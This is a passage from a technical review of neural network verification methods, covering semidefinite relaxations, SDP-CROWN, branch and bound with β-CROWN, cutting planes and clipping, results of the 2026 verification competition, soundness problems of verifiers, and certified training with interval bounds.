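
(A leaky ReLU returns a small fraction of a negative input instead of zero.)

The average time per solved query was 619 seconds with the selected constraints, 751 with the usual bounds, and 4,622 with constraints on nearly all neurons. Each method solved a different set of queries, so these averages cover different sets. On easy queries, the joint constraints only added time.

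About two thirds of the gain comes from one network, which has eight layers of 100 neurons. For each of the last four networks, all 36 queries concern a single digit. Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with other multi-neuron verifiers, and tests on datasets other than MNIST, to future work. The results suggest that a few well-chosen joint constraints can help more than many, at least when time is limited.

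### Semidefinite relaxations

For a ReLU with weighted sum z and output y, three conditions describe the function exactly: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y(y − z) = 0. The last means that y is either 0 or z. The triangle relaxation omits this condition because it contains the products y² and yz. A semidefinite relaxation keeps the products by treating each one as a new variable. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang applied this method to ReLU networks in 2018.

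If v is a list containing the number 1 and all the z and y values, the products of its entries form the matrix P = vvᵀ. This matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that tᵀPt is never negative for any list t, because tᵀPt equals (tᵀv)². The relaxation requires P to be positive semidefinite and to satisfy the ReLU conditions, but drops the requirement that P equal vvᵀ for some list v. The resulting problem is convex, and standard solvers can handle it.

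The products help most with L2 balls. Suppose the inputs of the small network lie in a disc of radius ρ instead of a square. Adding up the third condition for both neurons gives

y₁² + y₂² = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ ≤ ‖y‖₂ · ‖z‖₂,

so ‖y‖₂ ≤ ‖z‖₂. In this network z₁² + z₂² = 2(x₁² + x₂²), so ‖y‖₂ is at most √2ρ, and y₁ + y₂ is at most √2 · ‖y‖₂, which is at most 2ρ. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2ρ. This is exact, and the certified radius is again 1.25. The argument uses only squares and products, so the semidefinite relaxation retains it. The upper lines give only 2.5 − 2.41ρ and certify a radius of 1.04.

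However, the matrix has about n² entries for a layer of n neurons, and the time to solve the problem grows roughly with the cube of n. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware.

### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN uses the semidefinite relaxation only to improve the constant term in CROWN's linear bounds. CROWN's bounds have to hold on a box of weighted sums, but an L2 ball doesn't reach the corners of the box around it. In n dimensions, those corners are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

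Suppose the weighted sums z of a layer lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius R. For any slopes g and any λ above zero,

cᵀReLU(z) ≥ gᵀz − ½(λ(R² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ),

where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0). The number λ is the price of leaving the ball. The proof adds the term (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖₂² − R²), which is never positive inside the ball and so can only lower the value. The added term is a sum of squares with one square per neuron, so one can then minimise over each neuron separately. This adds one parameter per layer, and the program tunes it by gradient steps together with the slopes.

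When ẑ is zero and the slopes come from CROWN, the best λ gives a constant of −R‖min(g, 0)‖₂, compared with CROWN's −R‖min(g, 0)‖₁. In the small network, R is √2ρ and both slopes are −½, so the constant improves from −1.41ρ to −ρ and the bound becomes exact. The constant improves by at most a factor of √n, or about 32 for 1,000 neurons. Chiu and colleagues proved this only for a single layer of ReLUs with ẑ at zero and relied on experiments for deeper networks.

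The SDP-CROWN experiments covered nine networks, with 200 images each and perturbations measured in the L2 norm. The largest network, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million weights. At a radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the images in an average of 73 seconds each, while α-CROWN certified 2.5% in 47 seconds. An attack showed that at most 72.5% of the images could be certified.

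The radius is very small. An L2 change of 8/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by about a seventh of one step on the 0–255 scale. The team had also retrained all nine networks so that they stretch distances very little. Multiplying the layers' largest stretch factors is then enough to give a bound, and this certified 47.5% of the images in about a second. Such training lowers accuracy, and the three MNIST networks label only 79% to 89.5% of unaltered digits correctly.

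A full semidefinite verifier was still feasible on the smallest network, which has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At an L2 radius of 1, it certified 53% of the digits and took about 18 minutes per digit, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% and took 2.5 seconds per digit. Three verifiers that split the problem into cases certified 36% to 41%.

### Keeping the shape of the set

SDP-CROWN works less well on networks without this special training. A layer's weights usually turn a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in an upright one, whose axes line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 0.9x₂ from inputs in a disc of radius 1. Their values form a thin, tilted ellipse with half-axes of 1.95 and 0.05. The upright ellipse has half-axes of 2.0 and 1.9, so it is about 38 times as wide as the tilted ellipse in the direction where the tilted ellipse is narrowest.

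Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted ellipsoid as an additional constraint. They also tune the slopes freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. Handling the tilted ellipsoid exactly would require that no eigenvalue of a large matrix M, built from the layer's weights, exceed a number σ. The new method replaces this with a condition on each row that is stricter but much cheaper to check:

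Mᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ| ≤ σ,

where the positive numbers lᵢ are further parameters to tune. In convolutional layers most entries of M are zero, because two inputs interact only if some filter covers both, and the program skips the zeros.

The tests again covered only L2 perturbations and ReLU networks. They used the nine networks from the SDP-CROWN paper and five without the special training. The table shows certified accuracy and average time per image for those five and the largest of the nine. BICCOS, a verifier that splits the problem into cases and adds further constraints, had a limit of 150 seconds per problem.

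| Network | L2 radius | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image method | Upper limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 3% (2 s) | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0% (2 s) | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 5% (2 s) | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 75.5% |
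| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5% (3 s) | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 0.5% (3 s) | 13.5% (116 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, largest, special training | 8/255 | 2.5% (11 s) | 6% (140 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 66.5% (8 s) | 72.5% |

The affine-image method certified more images on all 14 networks than BICCOS and β-CROWN, the two verifiers in the comparison that use splitting, even though it does no splitting itself. On the five networks without special training, it certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more of the images than the best earlier method. These five networks are small, with about 4,800 hidden neurons for MNIST and 6,200 for CIFAR-10, and the method used the tilted ellipsoid only in their first layer. On the nine specially trained networks, where the enclosing ball is already nearly tight, the gain over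 SDP-CROWN was 2 to 11.5 points and probably comes mostly from the free slopes.

The comparison somewhat favors the new method over the splitting verifiers, because their kind of bound propagation works best for L∞ balls. The paper extends the theory to norms other than L2, including L∞, but reports no experiments with them, so there is no evidence yet that the new method would do better for L∞. L2 balls also matter beyond pixels. Chiu and colleagues give the example of changes to an image generator's inputs, for which L2 is the natural distance.

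For the smallest MNIST network at a radius of 1, the 2025 paper lists 53% of digits as certified by the full semidefinite verifier, but the attack in the 2026 paper puts the upper limit at 50.5%. These figures can't both be right if the two papers used the same network and images, as the later paper implies. The network or images may have changed slightly between the papers, or the semidefinite solver may have wrongly certified a few digits. Even if the true figure is a little below 53%, the full semidefinite relaxation probably still certifies more digits on this network than the affine-image method, which reached 44% in about two seconds per image.

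## Branch and bound: splitting the problem into cases

When a lower bound on the margin is negative, either the network is not robust or the bound is too loose. Branch and bound finds out which by dividing the perturbation set into cases and bounding each one separately. Each case has fewer unstable neurons, so its relaxation is tighter. A typical verifier works as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the current case. If it is positive, the case needs no further work.
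2. Otherwise, search the case for an input with a negative margin. If one turns up, report it as a counterexample and stop.
3. If the search fails, pick an unstable neuron and replace the case with two new ones. In one the neuron's weighted sum is at least zero (on), and in the other it is at most zero (off).
4. Repeat until no cases remain, which proves robustness, or until time runs out.

The small network from earlier has margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the verifier bounds each unstable ReLU from above with one line. The true smallest margin is 0.5, but the first bound is −0.5, so the verifier splits the first neuron. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU returns zero and the bound rises to 0.5, which proves this case. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns exactly x₁ + x₂, but the bound stays at −0.5. Splitting the second neuron in this case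 leaves no ReLU to relax, and both parts have a bound of 0.5.

| Case | The margin is at least | Smallest value on the square |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

The proof ends with three cases, only one fewer than the four possible on-off combinations. But in a network with 300 unstable neurons, proving a case after ten splits covers up to 2²⁹⁰ combinations at once.

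The point where a bound is lowest is a natural place to look for a counterexample. The third bound in the table is lowest at (1, 1), but the true margin there is 0.5, so that point is not a counterexample. At a radius of 1.5, the first bound is lowest along the edge x₁ = 1.5. The point (1.5, 0) on that edge has a margin of −0.5, so it is a counterexample, and the verifier would finish without splitting.

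Splitting neurons makes a verifier complete, at least in principle. Once every neuron in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and a linear program gives the exact minimum. A verifier can also split the input box, for example by halving the range of x₁. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but halving the range of one colour value out of 3,072 hardly changes anything. Input splitting may also never finish, because if the smallest margin is exactly zero, the boxes around that point can keep shrinking without the verifier reaching an answer.

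### β-CROWN: a multiplier for every split

All the bounds in the table hold on the whole square, so the proof never used the conditions that define the cases, but other bounds depend on them. Suppose the verifier is bounding the highest margin in the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and uses zero as the lower line for the second ReLU. The margin is then at most 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂). On the whole square this bound reaches 4.5, which is worse than the 2.5 available before the split, but it does so at (−1, −1), which is outside the case.

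β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, uses multipliers to bring such conditions into the bound. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative in this case, one can add any non-negative multiple of it to an upper bound:

margin ≤ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂), for every β ≥ 0.

On the square, the right side is at most 2.5 + 2|β − 1|. That gives 4.5 for β = 0, 3.5 for β = 0.5, and the exact answer, 2.5, for β = 1.

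In a larger network, each split neuron gets its own multiplier. The program adds this multiplier to the neuron's coefficient during CROWN's backward pass, then tunes all the multipliers together with the slopes α. The extra terms hardly change the calculation, and a graphics card can process many cases in parallel.

A linear-programming solver can handle the same conditions but takes much longer. Zhou and colleagues used both methods to tighten the ranges of neurons during a search. Their multiplier method took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics card, while a commercial solver took 2.47 seconds with similar accuracy, even though they stopped it after ten iterations.

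### Cutting planes and clipping

A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without removing any counterexample. One example is the joint constraint on the small network's ReLU outputs, y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. With this constraint, the first bound is already 0.5.

GCP-CROWN, from 2022, gives each cutting plane a multiplier of its own and can take the constraints from a mixed-integer programming solver. BICCOS, from 2024, derives them from the search. Suppose the verifier has proved the case in which neuron 5 is on and neuron 9 is off. No counterexample can then have that combination. If b is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, this becomes

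b₅ + (1 − b₉) ≤ 1,

which can tighten the bounds in other cases where the verifier hasn't yet split both neurons.

Clipping removes inputs that an earlier bound has already proved safe. For the small network, the first bound, 0.5 − x₁, is too weak to prove robustness on the whole square, but it is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so any counterexample must have x₁ ≥ 0.5. On this smaller box, both weighted sums lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2, so the upper lines are tighter. The new bound is 0.1, which proves robustness without any splits.

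Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Given a constraint aᵀx + c ≤ 0 that every counterexample must satisfy, and a positive coefficient aᵢ, the new upper limit on input i is

(−c − Σⱼ≠ᵢ min(aⱼxⱼ)) / aᵢ,

where each minimum is over the old range of xⱼ. The constraint can come from an earlier bound, as above, or from a split.

Relaxed clipping loses some information because it encloses the remaining inputs in a box. Complete clipping keeps the constraint and uses multipliers to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons. β-CROWN could in theory do this too, but there are so many hidden neurons that verifiers usually compute their ranges only once, at the start. Finding the best multiplier for a single constraint only requires sorting one candidate value per input. If there are several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time.

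Total time doesn't always fall in proportion to the number of cases. On 40 queries about the stability of a drone controller, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, but reduced the total time only from 115 to 84 seconds. On a set of networks for databases and video streaming, it halved the number of cases but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping took 1,166 seconds on the same set when the program clipped after each split instead of before.

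The benefit was largest on two harder control problems, where the verifier had to cover a large range of physical states. Without clipping, it reached the three-day limit on both. Complete clipping solved them in 22 and 29 hours, and the harder one took about 1.5 billion cases.

For image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues measured cuts and clipping separately and together. The table shows the percentage of queries proved.

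| Benchmark | Queries | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cuts | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 30 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 72 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, cuts and clipping together gained more than the sum of their separate gains, but 18.5% of the CIFAR-100 queries remain unresolved.

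### Choosing the neuron to split

Splitting on a poorly chosen neuron produces two cases that are each nearly as hard as the original problem, so the verifier does much of the same work twice. A poor choice does the most harm early in the search, because all later cases include that split.

A common rule called BaBSR ranks the unstable neurons by quickly estimating how much splitting each one would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the top few candidates from this ranking, tries each split, and keeps the one that gives the best bounds. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also try a second split inside each new case before scoring the candidate. This takes a lot of computation, so they do it only for the first few splits and then return to a faster rule.

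Their score favours splits that help both sides. In Marabou, the verifier that Shmuel and Katz extended with joint constraints, it counts how many other neurons become stable. If a neurons become stable in one case and b in the other, the score is

ab / (a + b + 1).

A split that stabilises nine neurons on one side and one on the other scores 0.8, while five on each side scores 2.3.

The trial splits can also yield facts that hold in every case. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum is at least 0.1 when a second neuron is on and at least 0.3 when the second neuron is off, the first neuron is always on, and the verifier never has to split it. On one set of queries, using such facts reduced the average time from 148 to 115 seconds.

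The results depend on the verifier. In Marabou, lookahead raised the number of solved queries from 30 to 47 out of 235 on a benchmark that describes inputs by the neurons they activate. With other settings for the number of candidates and the extent of the lookahead, Marabou solved as few as 36. On four MNIST networks the differences were small, and in two of the eight comparisons lookahead solved slightly fewer queries. Lookahead also slows down easy queries. It increased the time for one from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, though it reduced the time for a hard one from 538 to 66 seconds.

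The verifier α,β-CROWN combines α-CROWN, β-CROWN and the cutting planes. With this verifier, lookahead solved 619 of 1,072 queries, and FSB solved 617. On proofs that required splitting, lookahead was on average 15% to 24% faster, depending on the network. FSB already tries each split once, so there is probably less to gain from a second level.

### Better upper bounds

Branch and bound can also stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, and ordinary gradient attacks sometimes miss one. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, replace the attack with an optimisation problem that describes each ReLU exactly. For a neuron with weighted sum z and output y, it introduces two numbers p and q with

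z = p − q, y = p, p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, pq = 0.

The last condition forces at least one of the two numbers to be zero. If z is 2, p is 2 and q is 0. If z is −3, p is 0 and q is 3, and the neuron returns zero. A general-purpose solver then searches for the input with the smallest margin. It may find only a local minimum, but that input still gives a valid upper bound because the constraints describe the real network. In practice, the solver allows pq to be slightly above zero. Li and colleagues report that this changes the bound by less than 0.00001.

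They tested the method on 100 CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ radius of 0.03. Its upper bound was on average 0.003 above the true minimum margin, compared with 0.204 for a standard gradient attack. They report that the attack gave an upper bound on only 42% of the images, because they discarded its result whenever it found no counterexample. The 42% figure understates how often the attack gives a bound, since the margin at any permitted image is a valid upper bound. The attack takes about 0.002 seconds per image, while the new method can take up to 30 seconds.

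A better upper bound helps most when the network is not robust, because a counterexample ends the search. Proving robustness still requires a positive lower bound. In a test on ten MNIST images at a radius of 0.1, α-CROWN's lower bounds were on average 35.5 below the true minimum, while the new upper bounds were 0.43 above it. Almost all of the gap between the bounds therefore came from the lower bounds, which better upper bounds can't tighten.

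Li and colleagues also use the input found by the solver to guide the splits. They prioritize cases that match the pattern of on and off neurons at that input, since the true minimum is often nearby. On one hard image, this raised the lower bound faster than FSB did, with a clear difference after about 200 rounds, but one image is too few to show that the rule works in general.

E-Globe can also stop when the lower and upper bounds are close enough, even if zero lies between them. It then gives the smallest margin to within a chosen tolerance but does not determine whether the network is robust, so Li and colleagues classify the method as incomplete. The printed algorithm takes the highest lower bound among the cases as the overall bound, which is probably a misprint, because a sound verifier must take the lowest. On the small network, the printed version would report robustness after the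 first split, even though one case still has a lower bound of −0.5.

### The 2026 competition

In July 2026, thirteen tools took part in the yearly verification competition. The organisers ran them on rented machines of equal cost, and each team could choose a graphics card or more processor cores.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets nothing for an unanswered question, and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which prevents large benchmarks from dominating. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, for a maximum of 2,400 points. The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for eleven of the tools.

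| Tool | Points | Correct answers | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
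| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

The other two were SobolBox, the tool that only samples the network, and Agate, an early prototype.

α,β-CROWN had the top score, alone or shared, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its team had proposed seven of them, some with questions preselected so that CROWN alone couldn't answer them. Each team could also tune its tool to each benchmark, and the organisers would like to reduce such tuning in future. The ranking therefore partly reflects familiarity with the questions.

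Vibecheck came second, only 65 points behind the winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, such as α-CROWN's tunable slopes, with a search on the graphics card that its developers describe as "maybe new". The result suggests that an expert with a coding agent can now quickly match software that a large team has developed over several years. It doesn't show that a beginner could do the same, because Bak had worked on neural network verification for years and wrote nnenum, the tool in eleventh place. Vibecheck's lead over nnenum is partly due to nnenum running without a graphics card and entering only about half the benchmarks.

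SuperSimple, a baseline verifier written by Konstantin Kaulen, does no splitting. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them settles the question. It still answered 46% of the questions correctly. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proofs. The gap in proofs somewhat overstates the value of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and several benchmarks leave out the questions that simple bounds can answer. SuperSimple answered all but one of 150 questions about malware classifiers.

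### How large are the networks?

The competition's largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and classifies full-size ImageNet photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark. Some of those properties allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 colour values. When only one pixel can change, few neurons can switch between on and off, however large the network is. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a property is to verify.

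| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528, but some questions change one pixel | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
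| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The vision transformers are tiny compared with Swin-L, the transformer with the ImageNet record for robust accuracy, which has nearly 3,000 times as many parameters. The benchmark's designers used only two or three layers and a simpler form of normalisation, because transformers multiply neuron values together and are harder to bound than ReLU networks. The L∞ radius is 1/255, an eighth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10. The networks label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The tools would do better on a random sample, because the designers removed the easiest questions. These transformers account for 77 of the 209 questions that α,β-CROWN failed to answer correctly, and nearly all the others involve image classifiers.

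The collision-avoidance benchmark shows how much the methods have improved on small networks. When Katz and colleagues introduced it in 2017, questions took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of about two minutes per question, and α,β-CROWN's listed times for the first questions are mostly around two seconds.

The form of a network can make it harder to verify even if its behaviour stays the same. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing any output. For example, a neuron whose weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3 is always on and needs no relaxation. One can replace its output with

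2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which always equals z but contains two unstable neurons. Both leading tools answered all 120 questions in a benchmark built with this program, while NNV answered 57. A low certified accuracy can therefore result merely from how someone wrote the network down.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain bugs. The 150-point penalty for an incorrect result cancels fifteen correct answers. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 incorrect ones on the chatbot-filter benchmark. Its total there was −3,270 points, which the organisers count as zero.

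An incorrect result can be a false proof or a counterexample that fails the organisers' check. The published counts combine the two, although false proofs are much harder to detect. Agate had the most incorrect results, 955, and its developer reports a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim of a violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore go undetected if no tool finds a counterexample. ACT, for instance, reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the next best tool proved 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools, because they removed nearly all properties with known counterexamples. ACT also had ten incorrect results on two other benchmarks. Leaving ACT out of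 the transformer benchmark would raise the scores of both leaders but not change their order.

Two benchmarks address this problem with questions whose answers the designers already know. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles into networks, much like the construction used to show why exact verification is hard. The property to be verified is false for the 50 puzzles that have a solution and true for the 50 that don't. SuperSimple's 14 incorrect results and CORA's only one all occurred on this benchmark.

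The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, which contains networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. SuperSimple's attack found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. α,β-CROWN also gave its only incorrect result on this benchmark, so it ranked behind vibecheck there despite answering more questions correctly.

Rounding causes subtler errors. Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of digits, using floating-point arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent the exact sum. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. The order of operations therefore affects the result, and different machines may use different orders. If the true minimum margin is −0.0000001, rounding errors can make a computed lower bound positive and produce a false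 proof.

A verifier can avoid this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, though it then runs more slowly. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when run on an ordinary processor. Many other methods assume exact arithmetic, so their proofs, strictly speaking, apply to an idealised network rather than the one that runs.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints. Two tools could therefore disagree and both be right, if one proved the property as written and the other found a violation of the loosened version. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output also satisfies its constraints exactly, the counterexample counts and can refute another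 tool's proof. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample can't refute a proof.

Opposite answers can therefore still both earn points when the margin is extremely close to zero. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes the outcome reproducible within the competition, but borderline counterexamples might still pass on one machine and fail on another.

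A more thorough remedy for false proofs is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. For the small network, the proof could consist of the three final cases and their linear bounds. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole square, that each bound is valid in its case, and that none falls below 0.5. It could use exact fractions and would not need to repeat the search, so it could be much simpler than the verifier. Users would then have to trust only the checker, whether people or an AI agent wrote the verifier. The checker would still need to account for rounding in the deployed network, because a proof in exact fractions covers only the idealised one. The organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. The proofs could become very large, since a hard problem can take millions of cases.

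## Training networks so that they can be verified

The verifiers described so far work on trained networks. Certified training instead adjusts a network's weights so that even a simple bound comes close to the true minimum margin.

Ordinary training reduces a loss on the training images. With two classes, the usual loss is

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is the margin. Certified training puts a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set into the same formula. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the result is at least as high as the loss on any image in the set. Adversarial training uses the margin at an image found by an attack. The attack may miss the worst image, so this loss can be too low.

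The small network from the earlier comparison of bounds, with both inputs between −1 and 1, gives these values:

| Margin used in the loss | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the original input (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| At the worst input, if an attack finds it | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Lower bound from intervals | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Once training brings the loss in the last row below ln 2 (about 0.69), the bound is positive, which proves that the input is robust.

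### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP), which Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced as a training method in 2018, takes the lower bound from intervals, which need so little computation that training stays affordable. But in an untrained deep network the intervals widen from layer to layer, and the loss starts out enormous. Gowal and colleagues therefore began with a radius of zero and raised it over hundreds of passes through the training data. Meanwhile they moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the interval loss:

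κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss), with κ falling from 1 to 0.

CROWN-IBP, by Huan Zhang and colleagues, bounds the hidden layers with intervals and the output with CROWN's linear relaxation. A second weight, β, shifts training from this tighter bound to plain interval bounds.

IBP training makes intervals more accurate by changing what the network computes. Intervals are loose when an input reaches the output along several paths whose effects partly cancel, as x₂ does in the small network, so the training discourages such cancellation. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measured this effect on a small CIFAR-10 network with a tightness score, where 1 means that computing intervals layer by layer adds no looseness. The score rose to 0.98 as the training radius grew. A network without cancellation can express fewer functions, which is probably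 one reason IBP lowers ordinary accuracy.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

Newer methods try to keep the network verifiable with less of this pressure. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, computes the interval loss on a smaller box inside the permitted one:

SABR loss = interval loss on the box of radius τε around x̃.

An attack chooses the centre x̃, and τ lies between 0 and 1. In the small network with τ = 0.5, the attack would move the centre to (0.5, 0). The smaller box has an interval bound of −0.5 and a loss of 0.97, compared with a loss of 1.70 for the full box.

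MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, adds two losses:

MTL-IBP loss = α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss).

With α = 0.5, the small network's loss is 1.09. A low loss under SABR or MTL-IBP does not by itself prove that a network is robust, because a failure could lie outside SABR's small box or escape the attack in MTL-IBP. A verifier still has to prove robustness after training.

In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), De Palma and colleagues used held-out CIFAR-10 images to choose α, the weight on the interval loss. They chose 0.007 for an L∞ radius of 2/255 and 0.3 for 8/255, so a weight below one per cent can be enough at the smaller radius. The attack also matters more at 2/255, where MTL-IBP certified 63.2% of images with a multi-step attack, 62.7% with a single-step attack and only 36.1% without an attack. At 8/255, all three versions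 certified between 33.6% and 35.4%.

These losses don't make every network verifiable. On a PreActResNet-18, a standard network in research on adversarial training, *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that MTL-IBP, SABR and a closely related method produced no appreciable certified accuracy from interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) keeps the interval loss but replaces the attack loss with one that trains the network to imitate another network's scores.

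### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that intervals train better networks than CROWN, even though they give the loosest bounds in common use. They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five kinds of bound, and a larger one on CIFAR-10, then certified each network with the bound used to train it. They measured each method's tightness on one ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against L∞ radius.

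| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Continuous loss | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | yes | low |
| hBox (exact for stable neurons) | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | no | low |
| CROWN for the last layer only | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | no | high |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory | no | high |

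Intervals performed best in five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested, and were less than a point behind in the sixth.

If one bound is always at least as tight as another, it certifies every image that the looser one certifies, on any network. The best weights for the looser bound would therefore score at least as well under the tighter one. Since good weights exist for the tighter bounds, the trouble must be that training fails to find them. Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons for this.

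The loss can jump when the weights change slightly. Suppose a network computes 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. CROWN's usual rule puts a flat line below the ReLU if the range of x + w extends at least as far below zero as above it, and a line of slope one otherwise. At w = 0, the flat line gives the correct minimum of 1. At w = 0.01, the rule switches lines and the bound drops to 0.01, although the true minimum is still 1. Training follows the gradient, which describes only the slope at the current weights and does not account for such jumps.

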